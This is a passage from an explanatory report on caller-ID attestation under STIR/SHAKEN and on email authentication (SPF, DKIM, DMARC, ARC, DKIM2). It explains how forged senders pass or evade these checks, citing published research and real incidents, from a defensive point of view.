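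It doesn't follow that robocalls rarely have level A, because level A is so common. In August, 33.8 percent of all calls arrived with it, against 5.7 percent with B and 8.0 percent with C. Multiplying each share by its robocall rate gives, per 1,000 calls:

- level A: 338 × 0.016 ≈ 5.4 robocalls
- level B: 57 × 0.038 ≈ 2.2 robocalls
- level C: 80 × 0.078 ≈ 6.2 robocalls

On these numbers, about two in five signed robocalls had the highest level. The estimate is rough because the three shares add up to 47.5 percent instead of 54.8, and TransNexus does not explain the gap. Some robocalls are legal, such as a school's snow-closure message.

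Other groups have looked specifically at illegal calls and found more of them at the top level. The FCC cites a figure from Numeracle, a caller identity company, that 48 percent of illegal calls have level A. It also cites the American Bankers Association, which examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. Both groups want stricter rules. The bankers' sample contains only spoofed calls, so it cannot show how often a call with level A is fraudulent, but it does show that a fraudster posing as a bank can often get a good attestation.

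The worst signers gave out level A, the top level, at least as freely as everybody else. In August 2026, TransNexus found that the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave level A to 71 percent of their calls. Among all signed calls, the share was 62 to 71 percent, depending on which of TransNexus's totals is used as the denominator. The company had earlier reported even higher figures for such signers, with 89.4 percent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and 87.7 percent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026).

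Attestation is therefore informative on average, because most companies that assign level A have ordinary customers using their own numbers. It is weak against a careless signer, because a company that assigns level A to everyone adds no information, and a recipient's provider that looks only at the level cannot tell that company from a careful one. TransNexus advises recipients' providers to consider the signer's reputation as well, which makes sense because a signature reliably identifies the signer even when the level is wrong.

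Calls from invalid numbers are a simple test of carriers' carelessness, because no customer can have a right to such a number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyzes calls for telephone companies, reported figures for the first half of 2025 in comments that the FCC quotes. Certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, and the other carriers gave it to 57 percent. Money may be part of the reason. Seth Walton of TNS says that smaller carriers "face a fundamentally different financial calculus" in fighting robocalls.

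Carriers of any size have little incentive to check callers carefully. The caller pays the originating provider, while the people a careful check would protect are usually other companies' customers. Level A also makes a call less likely to be blocked, so a provider with doubtful customers has a reason to assign it.

The Governance Authority can revoke a provider's signing credential. It told the FCC that it had done so permanently on its own initiative only when providers failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It had also revoked credentials after FCC enforcement actions, and some providers had corrected their practices after complaints. The FCC thinks the authority may be too lenient.

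Honest providers face a practical difficulty too, which the FCC calls the knowledge gap. A business may get its numbers from one telephone company and place its calls through another, which has no record that the numbers belong to that business. With resellers, there may be several companies between the originating provider and the caller.

### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

On May 20, 2026, the FCC proposed to write the three levels into its rules and specify what a provider must do before using them. A provider would have to meet the FCC's requirements for vetting customers before claiming that it can identify a customer or, if the customer is another telephone company, the requirements for vetting companies that send it calls.

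To claim a verified association with a number, the provider would need better evidence than a promise. The FCC proposes to accept two kinds. The provider may have assigned the number to the customer itself, or the customer may present a delegate certificate, a signed statement from the company that assigned the number. This addresses part of the knowledge gap, because the originating provider could check the statement of a company that knows who holds the number. In the language of Lampson and colleagues, the permission would come from someone able to grant it. (Signed claims between software agents could work in a similar way.)

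A general statement that a customer will use only numbers it has a right to, like the one on Lingo's form, would no longer be enough. The FCC asks whether it should accept an agreement that lists the specific numbers.

The proposals would also prohibit providers from deliberately assigning a level that is too high or too low. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that some providers assign a low level to attract less scrutiny. Providers could not sell higher levels or threaten a customer with a lower one for refusing to buy a product. Companies that serve callers directly would have to choose the level themselves, which is meant to close the gap that resellers create.

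The notice also proposes requiring the Governance Authority to vet companies before giving them a signing credential, gather information from the group that traces calls, and report to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asks whether ten business days is a reasonable time for the authority to review evidence of wrongdoing, since a dishonest provider can send many calls in less time.

The FCC also asks whether stricter standards would justify a ban on blocking level A calls or labeling them as spam. The ban would help legitimate callers whose calls go unanswered because they are wrongly labeled. It would also make a false level A more valuable to a fraudster and stop the recipient's provider from acting on what it knows about the signer.

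The FCC had apparently not adopted these proposals by late November 2026. Its September 30 order on robocalls dealt with consumers' ability to control the calls they receive, according to National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026). The items it approved on October 29, which National Law Review also lists, included no rule on attestation.

The FCC did adopt robocall rules on November 19, but they concern access to telephone numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) describes a vote to keep several Chinese telecommunications firms from getting American numbers directly. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet calling providers will have to make new national security certifications before getting such access. A few days later, *FCC Proposes Tougher Robocall Blocking* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported another proposal, on blocking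 technology. In the meantime, providers still have considerable freedom to decide what evidence justifies level A, although the Lingo notice warned them that a blanket form is not enough.

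## What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check, and how a false name passes all three

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address during delivery and send a notice there if they cannot deliver the message. The reader sees the From address, which is part of the message itself. Similarly, the post office returns an undeliverable letter to the address on the envelope, whatever name appears on the letterhead inside.

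The two addresses may differ for innocent reasons. If a supplier hires a mailing company to send its invoices, undeliverable ones can go back to the mailing company while customers see the supplier's address.

When one server delivers mail to another, it gives the envelope addresses as commands and then transmits the message. Suppose the supplier in the 48,000-euro example is Norvik Castings and its head of finance is Ines Norvik:

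```
MAIL FROM:<billing@norvik-castings.example>
RCPT TO:<accounts@manufacturer.example>
DATA
From: "Ines Norvik" <ines@norvik-castings.example>
To: accounts@manufacturer.example
Subject: New bank details
```

The sending side fills in both sender addresses, and SMTP, the protocol for this exchange, originally had no step for checking either. Any computer on the internet could therefore send mail in somebody else's name, as *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) explains. Anyone with a mail server could have produced every line above.

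Engineers later added three checks that rely on DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, where a domain's owner can publish records for anyone to look up.

### SPF checks the server

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) has two inputs, the network address of the connecting server and the domain in the envelope address.

1. The receiving server looks up the envelope domain in DNS and finds the owner's list of servers that may send its mail.
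2. It compares the connecting server's address with the list.

An SPF check returns a pass or a fail, along with the domain checked. A domain owner who is unsure whether the list of permitted servers is complete can ask for a "soft fail", which receivers treat more leniently.

SPF does not check the From address, so a stranger can put his own domain in the envelope, pass SPF with his own server, and still write the supplier's address in the From field. The current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), also notes that many domain owners have listed very large ranges of servers because receivers were slow to enforce SPF. Anyone who can send through one of those servers may get an SPF pass that the owner never intended.

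### DKIM checks a signature

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's server signs the body and a chosen set of header fields with a private key. It adds the signature in a new header field that identifies the signing domain, the key and the fields covered. Checking the signature requires the signed message and the domain's public key.

1. The receiving server looks up the public key in DNS under the domain named in the signature.
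2. It uses the key to verify the signature over the chosen fields and the body.

A DKIM check returns a pass or a fail for each signature, with the signing domain. A pass also shows that nobody has altered the signed parts. An optional tag lets the signer cover only the beginning of the body, and anyone can then add text at the end without breaking the signature.

The signing domain doesn't have to match the From address either, so an attacker can sign a message with his own domain's key and put the supplier's address in the From field. The recipient can't infer much from a missing signature, because the supposed sender may not use DKIM (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026, *From Matrix to Metrics*).

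### DMARC checks the visible domain

DMARC connects the results of SPF and DKIM to the From address, which is the address the reader sees. It also uses a DMARC record that the owner of the From domain has published.

1. The receiving server takes the domain A from the From address and looks up its DMARC record. If there is no record, DMARC does not apply.
2. It collects the envelope domain E, if SPF passed, and the signing domain D of each valid DKIM signature.
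3. It tests whether any of these domains aligns with A.

The output is a pass if

(SPF passes and E aligns with A) or (a signature by D verifies and D aligns with A)

and otherwise a fail. If DNS errors prevent the server from completing the check, the result is neither.

The owner of A can choose strict alignment, which requires identical domains, or relaxed alignment, the default, which requires only that both belong to the same organizational domain. Under relaxed alignment, mail.norvik-castings.example aligns with invoices.norvik-castings.example. A separate domain such as norvik-payments.example would not align, even if Norvik owned it.

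Receivers used to find the organizational domain by consulting a public list of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which anyone can register a name. Under the 2026 standard, they instead remove parts of the domain from the left and look for a DMARC record at each shorter name, making at most eight lookups.

In the DMARC record, the domain owner also asks receivers to handle mail that fails in one of three ways: take no particular action ("none"), treat it as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or refuse it ("reject"). The receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the owner's policy is "reject", since forwarding and mailing lists can make legitimate mail fail. A receiver with no other evidence should quarantine the message instead. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take such precautions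 and doubt that their advice will change this.

### What the standard leaves out

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the document as RFC 9989 in May 2026 to replace a specification from 2015. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses only "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing". They exclude the following from its scope:

- the display name, the free text that the sender puts beside the address
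- domains that look similar to somebody else's
- the identity of anything other than a domain, such as a person or a company
- header fields other than From, including the Sender field where a secretary's mailbox goes
- the content of the message

SPF and DKIM do not validate the part of an address before the @ sign. A pass for ines@norvik-castings.example therefore applies only to the domain norvik-castings.example and does not show whether Ines wrote the message. Herr and Levine add that a pass is not a judgment of the message or the domain's owner, and that a receiver may reject mail that passes.

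### The supplier's name on a free-mail address

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a free email provider and types the supplier's name into the display-name box. The manufacturer's server might record the following headers, in which Return-Path preserves the envelope address:

```
Return-Path: <norvik.accounts@freemail.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.manufacturer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=freemail.example;
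    dkim=pass header.d=freemail.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=freemail.example
From: "Ines Norvik, Norvik Castings" <norvik.accounts@freemail.example>
To: accounts@manufacturer.example
Subject: New bank details for your next payment
```

He hasn't broken or evaded anything. The provider's own server sent the message, the provider signed it, and the From address really is at the provider's domain. If the DNS answers are genuine and the software reads the message correctly, each pass establishes one proposition:

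| Check | What a pass proves | What it proves here |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The envelope domain's published list includes the server that delivered the message. | The free-mail provider lists this server. |
| DKIM | Somebody with the signing domain's private key signed these fields and this text, and the signed parts have not changed since. | Somebody with the provider's key signed this message. |
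| DMARC | The From domain aligns with a domain that SPF or DKIM verified, so its owner's records authorize its use in this message. | The provider's records allow freemail.example after the @ sign. |

"Norvik Castings" does not appear in the last column. The checks identify the domain, and public records may identify the provider that owns it, but the provider didn't write the request and has no authority over where the manufacturer sends its money.

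A message that passes all three checks may not have come from the account named in its From address. Chen and colleagues found that most of the providers they tested did not sufficiently check the From address on mail from their own customers. One customer could send mail under another's address, and the provider's server would sign it automatically.

### A domain that differs by one letter

A clerk who reads the whole From line may notice that the supplier has never used a free-mail address. The fraudster can make this harder by registering a domain that resembles the supplier's, here with a lower-case L in place of the second "i":

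```
Return-Path: <ines@norvik-castlngs.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.manufacturer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=norvik-castlngs.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=norvik-castlngs.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=norvik-castlngs.example
From: "Ines Norvik" <ines@norvik-castlngs.example>
```

The fraudster owns norvik-castlngs.example, so he can list his own server for SPF, publish his own DKIM key and add a DMARC record with the strictest policy. All three passes are again correct, because they prove only that the domain's owner authorized the message.

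The real supplier's mail may do worse on these checks than the fraudster's. If the supplier has never published a DMARC record, its mail gets no DMARC result. If it has published one but its mailing company uses another domain for both the envelope and the signature, its genuine invoices fail DMARC. A manufacturer that treated a pass as a sign of honesty could therefore trust the fraudster's message over the supplier's.

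DMARC still helps here because it forces the fraudster to use a domain that differs from the supplier's. A program that compares the From domain with the one in the manufacturer's records will find the changed letter every time. Mail providers can also judge a domain by its past behavior, much as TransNexus advises telephone companies to do with call signers, and a domain registered last week has very little history.

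### When two programs read one message differently

The fraudsters in these examples display an address that they are entitled to use. In *Composition Kills*, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could sometimes display the supplier's exact address and still pass the checks. An email passes through several programs on its way to the reader, often from different developers. If one program verifies one identity and another program displays a different one, the reader sees an address that neither program has verified.

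The researchers first studied the email standards for places where a program might read a message in more than one way. They wrote messages that exploited these ambiguities and tried them on open-source mail software. They then tested 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, made up of the providers' 10 web pages and nine separate applications. They assumed that the impersonated site had set up all three checks correctly and that the receiving server rejected mail that failed. An attack counted as a success only if it passed the server's check and made the mail program show the impersonated address.

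Chen and colleagues found 18 kinds of attack. Six of the ten providers were vulnerable to attacks that exploited inconsistencies between programs inside the mail server. All ten were vulnerable to attacks that reused a genuine DKIM signature, and to attacks in which the server verified one address while the mail program showed another. Every mail program they tested was vulnerable to more than one attack.

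The simplest attack used two From lines, one with the attacker's address and one with the victim's. Apple's iCloud server checked the first line, and iCloud's web page displayed the second. The email standard requires exactly one From line, but Chen and colleagues found that 19 of 29 servers and mail programs accepted messages with more. All five servers in this group checked the first line, and 11 of the 14 mail programs also displayed the first. The attack worked only when a program displayed a different line from the one the server had checked, as did iCloud's web page and the Windows Mail application, which displayed the last.

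An attack on Gmail worked because its DKIM software and its DNS software read the same domain name differently. The attacker signed a message with his own key but named facebook.com as the signing domain. He filled the field that identifies the key with his own domain followed by a null character, which some programming languages treat as the end of a text. The DKIM software combined the two fields into one long name ending in facebook.com and requested the key stored there. The DNS software stopped reading at the null character and fetched a key from the attacker's domain. The signature matched that key, so Gmail displayed facebook.com to the reader as the message's signer.

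Another attack used the name that a sending server gives in its greeting when it first connects. SPF software may check this name as well as the envelope domain. The attacker gave his own domain in the greeting and a nonexistent subdomain of the victim's domain in the envelope. One SPF program found no list for the subdomain, checked the greeting instead, and reported a pass. A DMARC program then applied this pass to the envelope domain, which aligned with the victim's address in the From line. The message therefore passed DMARC, although neither program had verified that the victim's domain authorized it.

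For a careful reader, these attacks are more serious than a false display name because the address on the screen is exactly right. Chen and colleagues thought that even a conscientious security professional who used Gmail and didn't know about the attacks could not reliably have recognized many of the forgeries.

### What has changed since 2020

Chen and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies affected, received several thousand dollars in rewards, and released their testing tool so others could look for similar flaws. They marked the Gmail example as fixed in their conference slides. Their counts describe the software as it was in 2020, and providers may have fixed other flaws since.

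The 2026 standard addresses the greeting attack. DMARC software may now rely only on SPF's result for the envelope address and may not substitute a separate check of the greeting. Software that follows this rule would not have accepted the pass in the attack above, but programs already in use may not follow it until they are updated.

The DMARC standard still doesn't cover messages with several From addresses, although Herr and Levine warn that attackers can use them to avoid DMARC. They note that most such messages are abusive or unwanted, so a receiver may refuse them. A receiver that wants to check them can test every domain in the From field and apply the strictest policy among those that fail.

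Fixing the 18 attacks would not make the whole system safe. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen, 2020) soon described new ways to spoof a sender and proposed further defenses. Chen and colleagues recommend that providers parse messages strictly and block those with ambiguous addresses. This addresses the cause, because it leaves the next program less to misread. However, strict servers will sometimes refuse badly formatted but legitimate messages, which mail software has traditionally tried to accept.

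### Mail that fails the checks and arrives anyway

Sometimes the checks correctly identify a forgery, but the message still reaches the reader. Microsoft describes a wave of such mail that has become more visible since May 2025. Outsiders forged an organization's own domain so that their messages seemed to come from a colleague.

The affected organizations used Microsoft 365 for email but routed incoming mail first through their own server or another company's filtering service. Unless an organization configures that connection properly, Microsoft's software cannot check for spoofing correctly. In one example, the headers recorded an SPF failure, no DKIM signature, a DMARC failure and "action=none", and the recipient received a false warning about an expiring password. In another, a message with the same failures went to the spam folder, where a user could still open it.

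Some of the senders wanted money. In one scam, the From line combined the real name of the company's chief executive with the accounting department's address, and the message went to that address. The sender included an invented earlier exchange below the message, in which the chief executive discussed the bill. The sender also attached an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a letter supposedly from a bank, and asked for prompt payment to keep a discount. SPF had failed, but the DMARC result was "none", and the message reached the inbox. Microsoft calls "none" a permissive setting. Under RFC 9989, that result means the domain has no DMARC record, so its owner has not asked receivers to do anything.

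Microsoft attributes the problem to its customers' settings and rejects public reports that blamed its own Direct Send feature. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its examples support the narrower claim that the software had recorded the authentication failures before the messages arrived. Stricter DMARC and SPF policies and a correctly configured connection would have let the receiving system act on those failures. Neither change would stop a message from a look-alike domain, because that message would not fail the checks.

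### How many domains ask for enforcement

Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required DMARC from anyone who sends them at least 5,000 messages a day, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Länge and colleagues, a DMARC record with the policy "none" is enough to comply.

Many domains publish a DMARC record but don't enforce it. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records at 52.1 percent of the 1.8 million most popular domains in early 2026, up from 29.1 percent in 2023. Only 22.9 percent of the domains had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Artem Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, counted 458,467 domains with DMARC records among the top million and found that 46.9 percent of those enforced a policy on all their mail. That is about 215,000 domains, or 21.5 percent of the million, close to EasyDMARC's figure.

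Berezin also found that the share of publishers that enforce DMARC had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. A surge of new records could have lowered the share temporarily, even if no owners weakened their policies, because Herr and Levine advise newcomers to begin with "none" while they look for legitimate mail that fails the checks.

Popular sites do better. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) found full enforcement at 35,362 of the roughly 99,300 domains it covered from the top 100,000, or about 36 percent. The Internet Society dates the scan to August 14, 2026. In the top thousand, 72.3 percent published a DMARC record and 83.4 percent of those enforced it, or about 60 percent of the group.

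EasyDMARC and Palisade both sell email security services and benefit if readers worry about these gaps, although the records they count are public. A bigger limitation is that the lists rank domains by popularity. A maker of castings with a few dozen customers may not appear on any of them, so the manufacturer would have to look up its supplier's policy itself.

A policy of "reject" does not protect subdomains if the owner has set a separate policy of "none" for them. An attacker can then invent an address at support.norvik-castings.example without triggering the stricter policy. Länge and colleagues therefore count a domain as fully protected only if both policies are "reject".

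### What the reader has to notice

After a look-alike message passes all three checks, a person or a program still has to compare its address with the real one. A reader can't do that if the mail program shows only the display name. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the mail programs they tested did not explicitly display the results of SPF, DKIM or DMARC, which made those results especially hard to find on a phone. They tested only software, so their study can't show how many readers would have noticed a wrong address or heeded a warning.

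The scam Microsoft described did contain a visible clue, because the accounting department appeared to have written to itself. Microsoft thinks this might alert a reader but hasn't measured whether it does. A busy clerk could easily see the chief executive's name and read no further.

Labels have a more basic limitation, however attentive the reader is. Gmail has put a red question mark beside the sender of some mail it could not authenticate. Such a mark can warn about a forgery of the supplier's exact domain, but it would not appear on the free-mail or look-alike message, because both pass authentication. Chen and colleagues suggest an icon for verified domains, but the fraudster's messages would qualify for it.

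A reader could learn more from a company logo if whoever approved it had checked that the sender may use it. Under BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), domains that enforce DMARC can publish a logo for mail programs to show beside their messages. Palisade found that 87.3 percent of the eligible domains in its scan had not published one. So few domains use logos that a clerk who received the look-alike message would have no reason to find a missing one suspicious.

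## Forwarded and replayed mail with a genuine signature

SPF, DKIM and DMARC work best when a message goes straight from the sender's server to the recipient's, but a lot of mail passes through another server on the way. A graduate may have her old university account forward everything to her personal one, and a mailing list sends a copy of each message it receives to every member. In both cases the intermediate server, called the forwarder, accepts the message and delivers it again to an address the sender may never have seen.

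Suppose Ines Norvik writes to accounts@manufacturer.example, which automatically forwards mail to an outside bookkeeper. If the envelope still contains Norvik's domain, SPF fails at the bookkeeper's server because the forwarder isn't on Norvik's SPF list. A DKIM signature survives if the forwarder leaves the signed parts alone, but mailing lists often break it by adding a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body. If both checks fail, DMARC fails, and the real supplier's mail gets the same result as a forgery. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) gives this conflict as one reason why many domain owners keep their DMARC policy at "none".

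### Rewriting the sender's address

Liu and colleagues sent test messages through 16 email providers and four mailing-list services and worked out from the headers how each one forwarded mail. They found four methods:

| Envelope sender after forwarding | From address after forwarding | Usual result at the next server | Services using the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | SPF fails | Fastmail, Hushmail, iCloud, Mail.ru, Mail2World, Runbox, Yahoo |
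| Copied from the From address | Unchanged | SPF fails, unless the From domain lists the forwarder's servers | Outlook, Freemail.hu |
| The forwarder's | Unchanged | SPF passes for the forwarder, but DMARC needs an intact DKIM signature | GMX, Gmail, GoDaddy, Inbox.lv, Onet, Pobox, Zoho; Google Groups, Listserv, Mailman |
| The forwarder's | The forwarder's | SPF and DMARC pass for the forwarder | Gaggle |

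When a forwarder rewrites the envelope address, the message passes SPF, but the pass identifies the forwarder, so the recipient has to trust the forwarder not to forward forgeries. Rewriting the From address as well gets the message through DMARC, but the reader sees the mailing list as the sender. The recipient then has to rely on the list to have checked the original sender when the message arrived, and the mailing list service Gaggle did not enforce DMARC.

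### A signed record of earlier checks

Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to keep the original address while giving the next server a record it could check. When a message arrives, the forwarder runs the usual checks and writes the results into new header fields. It then signs those fields together with the message, including any changes it has made. If the message later fails DMARC, the recipient's server can see from the record that the checks passed before the forwarder changed anything.

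In Lampson and colleagues' terms, this is the forwarder quoting its own earlier observations. The signature proves which forwarder made the record, but a dishonest forwarder can sign a false one, so receivers have to decide which forwarders to believe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gmail accepted ARC records from Fastmail, Pobox and its own servers. A small university could sign accurate records for years and get no benefit from a receiver that had never added it to its list of trusted forwarders.

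Azad (2026), in *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)*, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gave its DMARC group a new charter on April 16, 2026, solely to move ARC to "Historic", the label for retired specifications.

### Four assumptions in the checks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use forwarding to get a forged address past the checks. They opened accounts at all the services and sent real and forged mail through every combination of forwarder and recipient, using test domains with each of the three DMARC policies. They counted an attack as successful only if the forgery reached the inbox without a warning.

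They identified four assumptions that hold well enough for direct mail and fail when a forwarder is involved:

- *Domain owners ask receivers to act on failures.* Liu and colleagues cite a figure of about two-thirds of the million most popular domains with a policy of "none" in May 2020, which probably means two-thirds of those that had a DMARC record.
- *Each domain sends from its own servers.* All 16 providers shared servers among their customers. A company that lists its provider's servers for SPF has also listed servers that strangers use.
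- *The spam folder is good enough for a forgery.* Outlook, Fastmail, GMX, Inbox.lv and Pobox put mail there even when the domain's owner had asked receivers to reject it.
- *A user who exempts a sender from DMARC risks only his own inbox.* Every provider allowed such exemptions in some form. If the user also forwards his mail, the exempted forgery goes on to somebody else.

Three features of forwarding services made these assumptions dangerous. Ten providers allowed open forwarding, in which users can forward their mail to any address without its owner's consent. Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru relaxed their checks on mail forwarded by certain large providers. iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox added valid DKIM signatures to forwarded mail that appeared to come from their customers' domains, even when the mail was forged.

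### A forged message from the State Department

The attack with the widest reach combined several of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it with an invented address at state.gov, the US State Department's domain, which had a policy of "reject":

1. The attacker opens a personal Outlook account, adds bush@state.gov to its list of trusted senders, and sets it to forward everything to the victim's Gmail address.
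2. From his own server, he sends that account a message with bush@state.gov in the From field. The message fails DMARC. Outlook would normally put it in the spam folder, but the trusted-sender list overrides this.
3. Outlook forwards the message and copies bush@state.gov from the From field into the envelope.
4. Gmail looks up state.gov's SPF list. The State Department uses Outlook for its own mail, so the list includes Outlook's servers. SPF passes, the two domains match, and DMARC passes too.

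Gmail's pass was correct, because the connecting server was on the State Department's list. Outlook erred when it took an address it had just failed to verify and sent it on in a form that other servers would accept as verified.

The same attack worked through five other providers. An attacker could impersonate any domain whose SPF record included one of the six, except for a few prominent domains that Outlook seemed to protect specially. Liu and colleagues found that more than 12 percent of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32 percent of US .gov domains were vulnerable. The attacker could send the forged mail to recipients anywhere.

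The other attacks were narrower. Gmail's relaxed checks let through forged mail from alipay.com, a payment company's domain whose policy was "quarantine", because the mail came through Outlook. Zoho misread ARC records, so mail forwarded through Fastmail could carry any address, even one at a domain whose policy was "reject". Mailing lists could also make forged mail pass authentication. An attacker wrote to a university's list under the name of one of its members, and the university's policy of "none" let the message in. The list then put the university's domain in the envelope and sent the message to everyone on it, and the message now passed SPF and DMARC. Someone had used this last method for phishing at the researchers' own institution, which was part of the reason for the study.

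These results describe the services as they were before publication in 2023. Gmail, Hushmail and Freemail fixed the reported problems, and Zoho fixed its handling of ARC. Microsoft partly fixed the problem by rejecting forged mail from domains with a DMARC policy of "reject". Apple stopped forwarding mail that failed DMARC, except from domains with a policy of "none", and Gaggle promised to start enforcing DMARC. Mail2World tried spam filters but remained vulnerable. Runbox didn't consider the findings vulnerabilities and thought monitoring accounts after complaints was enough.

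Runbox's answer makes some commercial sense, because open forwarding is convenient for a provider's own users and the forgeries reach other companies' customers. Telephone companies have a similar incentive to sign calls carelessly.

Liu and colleagues recommend that providers obey a DMARC policy of "reject", but the 2026 DMARC standard forbids rejecting a message solely because of that policy. A provider can reconcile the two by putting a doubtful message in its own user's spam folder, as the standard advises, and refusing to forward it to anyone else. Hushmail fixed the problem by no longer forwarding mail that fails DMARC, and the same rule at Outlook would have stopped the state.gov attack at the third step.

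### Google's alert about a subpoena

In the forwarding attacks, the message was forged from the start. In April 2025, Nick Johnson, lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, received a phishing email with a genuine Google signature. It told him that a law enforcement authority had served Google with a subpoena for the contents of his account. A link led to a copy of Google's support page and then to a false sign-in page for collecting passwords. Johnson wrote that the email "really was sent from no-reply@google.com". The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025) sets out how the attacker did it, drawing on Johnson's posts and an analysis by EasyDMARC:

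1. The attacker registered a domain and opened a Google account with an address beginning "me@" at that domain.
2. He created an OAuth application, a program that can ask for access to people's Google accounts. In the box for its name, he entered the entire text of the phishing message.
3. He gave the application access to his own account. Google automatically sent him a security alert, which included the application's name, and signed it.
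4. He forwarded the alert, unaltered, from an Outlook account. It passed through a custom mail service and then through PrivateEmail, a service run by the company Namecheap, which delivered it to the victim's Gmail account.

EasyDMARC's chief executive said the message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The SPF pass would have been for the relaying company, since Gmail listed the message as mailed by a privateemail.com server. That domain doesn't align with Google's, but DMARC needs only one aligned result, and Google's DKIM signature provided it.

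Gmail showed no warning and filed the message in the same conversation as real security alerts. It displayed the recipient as "me", its usual shorthand for the reader's own address, because the attacker had chosen that name for his account. One clue was in Gmail's details, which showed that Google had signed the message but an unrelated server had mailed it. The other was the link, which led to sites.google.com, where any Google user can publish a page. Malwarebytes' *All Gmail users at risk from clever replay attack* (2025) credits Johnson with noticing where the link led.

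### Two separate failures

The first failure was that Google signed text written by the attacker. Its software inserted the application's name into an alert as a label, but the attacker had made the name longer and more alarming than the rest of the alert, and readers had no way to tell which sentences came from Google.

Google first closed Johnson's report as "Working as Intended", according to Malwarebytes, but later agreed to fix the problem. By the end of April it had restricted what developers could enter as an application's name (IT Brew, *Google restricts app-name parameters in response to ‘sophisticated’ phishing attack*, 2025). It told the British consumer organization Which? that it had shut down the mechanism that created the email. This closes one route for attackers, but any service that repeats customers' text in its own signed notices may have others, and it has to find them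 one at a time.

The second failure was that the signature was as valid for Johnson as for the attacker. Google had sent the alert to one address, but DKIM does not sign the envelope, so the signature did not tie the message to that delivery. The signature can cover the To field that readers see, but a mail server can't require that field to match the actual recipient, because mailing lists and blind copies legitimately produce a mismatch. Sending a signed message on to people the signer never chose is called DKIM replay.

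Fixing either failure would have stopped this attack, but each fix leaves other attacks possible. If the alerts had been harmless, the attacker would have had nothing worth replaying, and if signatures had been tied to one recipient, he could have sent the false subpoena only to himself. Tying signatures to a recipient would not help, however, if an invoicing service let customers enter both a note and the recipient's address. A fraudster could have the service send his note straight to the victim, and the signature would still verify.

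### What a domain's signature proves about the author

A DKIM signature identifies a domain rather than an author, so its value as evidence of authorship depends on how that domain produces its mail. For ordinary staff mail at a well-run company, a valid signature is fair evidence that somebody with an account there sent the message. It is much weaker evidence of who wrote an automatic notice, because the company's software composes the message and a customer may have supplied part of it.

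A signature made with the author's own key would be better evidence. PGP, the best-known system of this kind, has existed for decades, but Liu and colleagues describe it as a niche product with security and usability problems. Email authenticates domains instead because nobody has found a practical way to connect keys to individual people at scale.

### Would an expiry date have helped?

DKIM lets the signer include an expiry time, which would help against old mail, but doesn't require one. If Norvik Castings announced a new bank account two years ago and has since closed that account, a replayed copy of the announcement could still misdirect the 48,000 euros.

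An expiry time on the signature would have done little against the Google attack, because the attacker could produce a fresh alert whenever the last one expired. Tying the signature to a recipient would have helped more. The signed tokens on American telephone calls already include the number called, along with the time.

Email can't copy that design unchanged, because a signature valid for only one address would fail whenever someone legitimately forwarded the message. Forwarders would have to add their own signatures for each new recipient.

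### The DKIM2 drafts

The main idea of DKIM2, a proposed replacement for DKIM by engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, is to tie each signature to one step of delivery. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) has each system that sends a message on add a numbered signature covering the envelope sender and recipient for that step. The next server compares these addresses with the ones in the actual delivery. It also checks that each step starts where the previous one ended, so a message sent to a university can only continue from the university. The proposal calls the result a chain of custody.

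A forwarder that alters the text has to include instructions for undoing the change. The recipient's server can then remove a mailing list's footer, recover the original message and verify the first signature. A message doesn't count as fully verified if the forwarder declares that the earlier text cannot be recovered, if any signature is more than 14 days old, or if the message has several From addresses. The DMARC standard leaves that last case open.

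Under these rules, Google would have signed its alert for delivery to the attacker's "me@" address. If the attacker had then sent a copy directly to Johnson, the recipient would not have matched the signed address and the check would have failed.

The attacker owned the domain that received the alert, so he could still have published a key for it and signed the next step as a forwarder, naming Johnson as the recipient. That would have completed the chain. As the draft stands, the message could then pass, because Google's address in the From field would count as authentic as long as nobody had changed it since Google signed.

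He would lose his anonymity as a forwarder, because his domain would appear in a signed record and the recipient's provider could judge it by its reputation. DKIM2 also requires a forwarder that sends copies to several addresses to mark them as such. A large provider that receives thousands of copies of one original without that mark has good reason to suspect a replay. Clayton and colleagues concede that counting doesn't help a system that receives only one copy, so a careful attack on one accounts department would be harder to detect than a mass mailing.

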